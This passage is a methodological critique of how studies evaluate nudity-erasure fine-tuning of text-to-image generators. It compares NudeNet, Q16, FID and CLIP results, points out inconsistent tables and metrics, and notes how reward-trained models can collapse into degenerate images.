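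Training can still exploit flaws in this reward, but they will be CLIP's flaws rather than a body-part detector's, so NudeNet is a fairly independent check. It may not be fully held out, though, because Kumar and colleagues chose α by searching for a good "validation nudity rate". If they measured that rate with NudeNet, its results influenced the choice of model.

### Results from the training detectors

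Han and Lee trained their controller on 1,400 I2P prompts and 1,400 ordinary captions, then tested it on 647 other I2P prompts. An image counts as unsafe if its combined score, 0.4 times NudeNet's score plus 0.6 times the moderation service's, is above 0.5.

With these weights, NudeNet can't flag an image on its own. Even its maximum score contributes only 0.4, so the picture passes unless the moderation score is above about 0.17. The paper calls the moderation model "text-moderation-latest", which suggests a model for text, and doesn't explain how the model scored pictures.

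The flagged rates for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the unmodified I2P prompts were as follows. The five entries between the original model and Han and Lee's method are earlier safety methods.

| Method | Training detectors | Q16 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41% | 43% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (maximum) | 23% | 25% |
| SAFREE | 21% | 23% |
| PurifyGen | 22% | 24% |
| UCE | 23% | 25% |
| RECE | 31% | 33% |
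| Han and Lee | 21% | 20% |

Han and Lee conclude that their method's advantage doesn't depend on the training detectors, since Q16 was "never used during training". But in this test, their method only ties with SAFREE on the training detectors. It leads by three points on Q16 because its rate is one point lower there than on the training detectors, while SAFREE's is two points higher.

Each of the other six models in the table has a Q16 rate exactly two points above its rate on the training detectors. The gap is also exactly two points for these six models on prompts designed to defeat safety methods, and on both sets of prompts for Stable Diffusion 2.0, so all 24 gaps are identical. The gaps do vary for Stable Diffusion 3.0. The identical gaps are strange because two evaluators this different should disagree about many images. Even if they disagreed about only 5% of the 647, chance would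 typically move the gap by about a point from one test to the next. The paper doesn't explain the pattern, which could come from an error in preparing the table. The Q16 test is weak evidence until someone repeats it.

Even accurate Q16 rates would be weak evidence about nudity, because only 100 of the 647 test prompts come from I2P's sexual category and the Q16 results combine all seven categories. On those 100 prompts, the training detectors flagged 44 images from the original model and 19 with the controller. Q16 found about 6% of generated nudes in the test by Liu and colleagues. At that rate, if the 25 fewer flags mean 25 fewer nudes, Q16 would flag one or two fewer images. Q16 is better suited to testing the broader claim that the controller also reduces violent and shocking content.

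The results on sexual prompts also don't establish that the controller is better than SAFREE. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the training detectors flagged 19 of 100 images for the controller and 21 for SAFREE. On the prompts designed to defeat safety methods, they flagged 12% of the controller's images and 13% of SAFREE's. Han and Lee report that the controller's overall advantage over SAFREE is statistically significant, but that test uses the continuous score the controller was trained to lower. They also give the controller's overall rate as 21% in the main results and 19% in a later comparison of design choices, a difference as large as most of its leads over SAFREE.

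### Nudity counts from NudeNet

The other studies have a better main evaluator, NudeNet, which they did not use in training. Han and Li trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on just four prompts, "nudity", "sexual", "naked" and "erotic". Their method, ForceForget, rewards images that NSFW-Detection-DL rates as neutral and penalises those it rates as pornographic. *FlowErase-RL* uses the same detector to train FLUX.1 Schnell on pairs of prompts written by GPT-4, one with nudity and one without. Both studies then generated images from all 4,703 I2P prompts and checked them with NudeNet. Han and Li set its threshold to 0.6, while *FlowErase-RL* used the default.

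| Study and generator | All detections, before → after | Without feet, bellies and armpits |
|---|---|---|
| Han and Li, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 810 → 38 | 435 → 10 |
| Kumar and colleagues, main version | 646 → 31 | 304 → 4 |
| Kumar and colleagues, "unsafe anchor" version | 646 → 15 | 304 → 3 |
| *FlowErase-RL*, FLUX.1 Schnell | 602 → 53 | 213 → 28 |
| *FlowErase-RL*, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 743 → 29 | Not given |

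The measured 95% drop in nudity is a good result, and NudeNet's misses are unlikely to explain most of it. If ForceForget had only made nudity harder for NudeNet to detect, without reducing it, NudeNet's recall would have had to fall by a factor of 21, from about 57% to under 3%, to produce that drop. If recall had merely halved, nudity would still have fallen by about 91%. This calculation is rough because NudeNet counts body parts, while the 57% refers to images.

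Han and Li also trained a version without the nudity detector, NSFW-Detection-DL, using only the reward for matching a description without sexual words. CLIP computes this reward, which also favours images that match the phrase "a photo of person wearing cloth". After 50 epochs, NudeNet found no nudity in 93.89% of the images from I2P's sexual prompts. The share before training was probably near the 78.3% that they report for the very similar Stable Diffusion 1.5. Flaws in NSFW-Detection-DL can't explain that gain, because this version never used it. With both rewards, the share reached 97.96%.

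The small counts that remain are less reliable for ranking methods. Kumar and colleagues' total of 15 is the lowest in their table, compared with 23 for AdvUnlearn, but 21 of AdvUnlearn's detections are feet or armpits. Without feet, bellies and armpits, AdvUnlearn has two detections, Kumar and colleagues' versions have three and four, and another recent method, SAeUron, has eight. The counts of two, three and four are too close to rank.

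*FlowErase-RL* shows why it helps to publish the count for each body part. Detections of female breasts fell from 188 to 13, but detections of male genitals rose from 4 to 11. With so few detections, the rise could be due to chance or to NudeNet errors. It could also mean the reward detector is worse at recognising male nudity. A person could check whether the 11 detections are correct by looking at no more than 11 images.

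The same paper reports an "attack success rate" of 8.80% on I2P and describes it as a comparison of the shares of flagged images before and after training, but the figure is the ratio of the two detection totals, 53 divided by 602. It does not measure the share of images that contain nudity or the share of originally nude images that remain nude.

Results also depend on the prompts and the generator. On three sets of prompts designed to bring back erased concepts, NudeNet flagged only one of the 1,557 images from ForceForget on Stable Diffusion 1.4. When Han and Li applied the method to SDXL, a larger generator, NudeNet passed 99.03% of the images from the I2P prompts but only 89.47% of those from the Ring-A-Bell prompts, where it flagged about 30 of 285. The I2P result alone would therefore make the method look more effective on SDXL than it was.

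### When NudeNet and Q16 disagree

Han and Li also tested a separate version of ForceForget, trained to avoid both nudity and violence, using a version of Q16 that other researchers had fine-tuned on unsafe images. The table compares the rates at which this version of Q16 flagged images from I2P's sexual prompts with NudeNet's detections on all the I2P prompts.

| Method | NudeNet detections | Fine-tuned Q16, sexual prompts |
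|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 810 | 35.6% |
| SafeGen | 405 | 33.6% |
| Selective Amnesia | 271 | 22.9% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (maximum) | 220 | 26.2% |
| Concept Ablation | 176 | 30.0% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 133 | 23.8% |
| MACE | 117 | 12.5% |
| RECE | 92 | 25.2% |
| SAFREE | 85 | 28.6% |
| Co-Erasing | 53 | 26.0% |
| DuMo | 45 | 33.1% |
| ForceForget | 38 (nudity only) | 13.2% (nudity and violence) |

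For the ten earlier safety methods, the Spearman correlation between the NudeNet and Q16 columns is −0.02, so a method's rank on NudeNet doesn't help predict its rank on Q16.

DuMo has the fewest NudeNet detections of the ten, but Q16 flags its images almost as often as those of the original model. If each rate comes from one image for each of the 931 sexual prompts, the gap of 2.5 points could be due to chance. MACE has more than twice as many NudeNet detections as DuMo but the lowest Q16 rate in the table. Its Q16 rate is lower than ForceForget's by only about seven images, which could easily be due to chance.

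DuMo's images may still be sexual without showing bare body parts, or NudeNet may miss nudity in them. Q16 may also be reacting to something other than sexual content, and the rates for the other I2P categories support this explanation. A classifier that responded strongly to nudity should flag more images from the sexual prompts than from the others. For the original model, the fine-tuned Q16 flagged between 32.5% and 36.5% of the images in each of the seven categories, and the rate was lower for sexual prompts than for illegal activity. For DuMo, the sexual category had the fourth-highest rate of the seven.

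DuMo's high Q16 rate is therefore poor evidence that it fails to remove nudity, as are the low rates for MACE and ForceForget that they succeed. NudeNet is the better measure of nudity here, but it can't show whether DuMo's images are still suggestive.

Kumar and colleagues' two versions, whose best results their abstract combines, produce another disagreement:

| Measure | Original | Main version | "Unsafe anchor" version |
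|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet, all detections | 646 | 31 | 15 |
| NudeNet, without feet, bellies and armpits | 304 | 4 | 3 |
| Q16, sexual prompts | 60.2% | 11.60% | 27.18% |
| Q16, average of all categories | 48.9% | 18.07% | 33.43% |

NudeNet's results for the two versions are almost the same when feet, bellies and armpits are left out, but Q16's differ greatly. On 931 sexual prompts, Q16's rates would mean about 108 flagged images for the main version and 253 for the other, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

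Kumar and colleagues say the "unsafe anchor" version penalises unsafe images without rewarding safe alternatives, which harms its performance on other kinds of content. For example, it may cover the body but keep a sexual pose or setting, which Q16 could detect and NudeNet could not. In two categories, harassment and illegal activity, Q16 flags images from this version slightly more often than images from the original model.

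The 60.2% for the original model is hard to reconcile with Q16's low recall in Liu and colleagues' test. The I2P images may contain nonsexual content that Q16 flags as offensive, or the figure may be a copied baseline that combines Q16's flags with NudeNet's. The drop from 60.2% to 11.60% is large enough to suggest a real change in the images, but it doesn't show how much of that change was in sexual content.

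Both papers also find that training against nudity lowers Q16's rates for other kinds of content. Kumar and colleagues trained the main version mostly to avoid nudity, yet Q16's rate for violence fell from 46.3% to 17.33%. They interpret this as evidence that safety training generalises, but the model could instead be producing blander pictures whatever the prompt. Q16 can't distinguish these explanations because a dull picture and a deliberately safe one can get the same score.

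### Companion measures

Kumar and colleagues compared several rewards, and their results show why a nudity score needs a measure of image quality alongside it. Their "unsafe score" comes from NudeNet. Their table also gives the CLIP score (higher is better) and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a set of images is from a reference set (lower is better).

| Reward | Unsafe score | CLIP score | FID |
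|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.99 | 27.07 | 90.91 |
| SafeCLIP, 2,000 ordinary prompts | 0.700 | 28.41 | 91.84 |
| SafeCLIP, 7,000 ordinary prompts | 0.246 | 28.76 | 99.59 |
| The same, with a penalty from a vision-language model | 0.151 | 28.44 | 103.40 |
| Penalty for matching unsafe prompts only | 0.018 | 23.31 | 167.49 |
| Shifted-prompt reward | 0.002 | 28.74 | 98.52 |

The SafeCLIP rewards favour images that match ordinary prompts and penalise those that match unsafe ones. The penalty-only reward is the CLIP score for the unsafe prompt multiplied by −1, so the easiest way to score well on it is to produce images that match nothing. According to Kumar and colleagues, the model collapsed into "structureless images". NudeNet correctly found hardly any nudity in them, so the penalty-only reward would rank second of the six on the unsafe score alone. FID and the CLIP score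 both reveal the collapse.

FID values are comparable only within the same test. In another table in the same paper, the original model has an FID of 37.35. Each row below therefore compares a model only with its own starting point, using ordinary prompts from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs:

| Study and generator | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|
| Han and Lee, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 14.43 | 15.76 |
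| Han and Li, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 19.59 | 26.73 |
| Kumar and colleagues, main version | 37.35 | 52.28 |
| *FlowErase-RL*, FLUX.1 Schnell | 21.98 | 21.27 |
| *FlowErase-RL*, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 34.86 | 56.38 |

FID rose in four of the five tests, by 40% or more in two of them. Kumar and colleagues attribute their increase mainly to training on generated images, which differ from the COCO photographs, and argue that FID doesn't directly measure how good a picture looks. That is fair, but a rise this large still means that safety training also changed ordinary images.

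The *FlowErase-RL* results depended heavily on the generator. On FLUX.1 Schnell, the method cut detections by 91% with almost no change in FID. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it cut them by 96%, but FID rose by 62% and the CLIP score fell from 33.11 to 28.35. Judged by detection counts alone, the method would seem to work better on Stable Diffusion.

Companion measures can also overlap with the reward. *FlowErase-RL* reports that the CLIP score for FLUX.1 Schnell rose from 31.33 to 32.57, above the original model's score. But CLIP was part of the reward, so training directly rewarded a higher score. Han and Lee, and Han and Li, also include CLIP in both the reward and the evaluation. A rise in the CLIP score is therefore much less informative in these studies than a fall, which means that quality dropped on a measure that training was meant to protect.

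Kumar and colleagues use GenEval, which tests whether images contain the requested objects, numbers, colours and positions. The original model scored 42.08% and their main version scored 47.83%, but the main version had an advantage because they had trained it on more than 7,100 prompts similar to GenEval's. A version trained only on nudity prompts scored 44.12%, so safety training didn't damage this ability, but the GenEval-like prompts may account for much of the main version's larger gain. Accuracy rose from 39.65% to 61.36% on images with two objects but fell slightly on counting.

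A model that stops drawing people will also stop drawing nudes, and none of these measures directly checks whether a model can still draw people. Han and Li tested this with 2,750 images of 110 celebrities and a program that recognises famous faces. The program identified the right person in 90.7% of ForceForget's images. MACE and Co-Erasing often failed to produce a recognisable likeness, which their NudeNet totals don't measure.

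Han and Li also report that ForceForget sometimes lowers the quality of harmless pictures, and that training with a reward can push a generator towards cartoons or illustrations. This change in style could also affect the nudity count, because weaker classifiers often missed generated images in an artistic style in tests by Qu and colleagues. If ForceForget draws more people as cartoons, NudeNet's recall may be lower after training than before. Han and Li don't report how often the style changes, but someone could measure it by sorting a few hundred images into photographs and drawings.

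### Checks by people

None of the four studies (Han and Lee, Han and Li, Kumar and colleagues, and *FlowErase-RL*) reports having people label its final images for sexual content. All four print example pictures, which can show what a typical success or failure looks like. But the researchers chose the examples, and a dozen pictures are too few to establish how often a method succeeds or fails.

Human labels would be most useful where the evaluators disagree. If Q16 flagged 33.1% of DuMo's images from 931 sexual prompts, it flagged about 308. People could sort these into nudes, clothed but sexual pictures, and pictures with no sexual content, which would show whether NudeNet had missed sexual content or Q16 had flagged images wrongly. Having three people judge each image would cost about $26 at the rate Schramowski and colleagues paid their crowdworkers.
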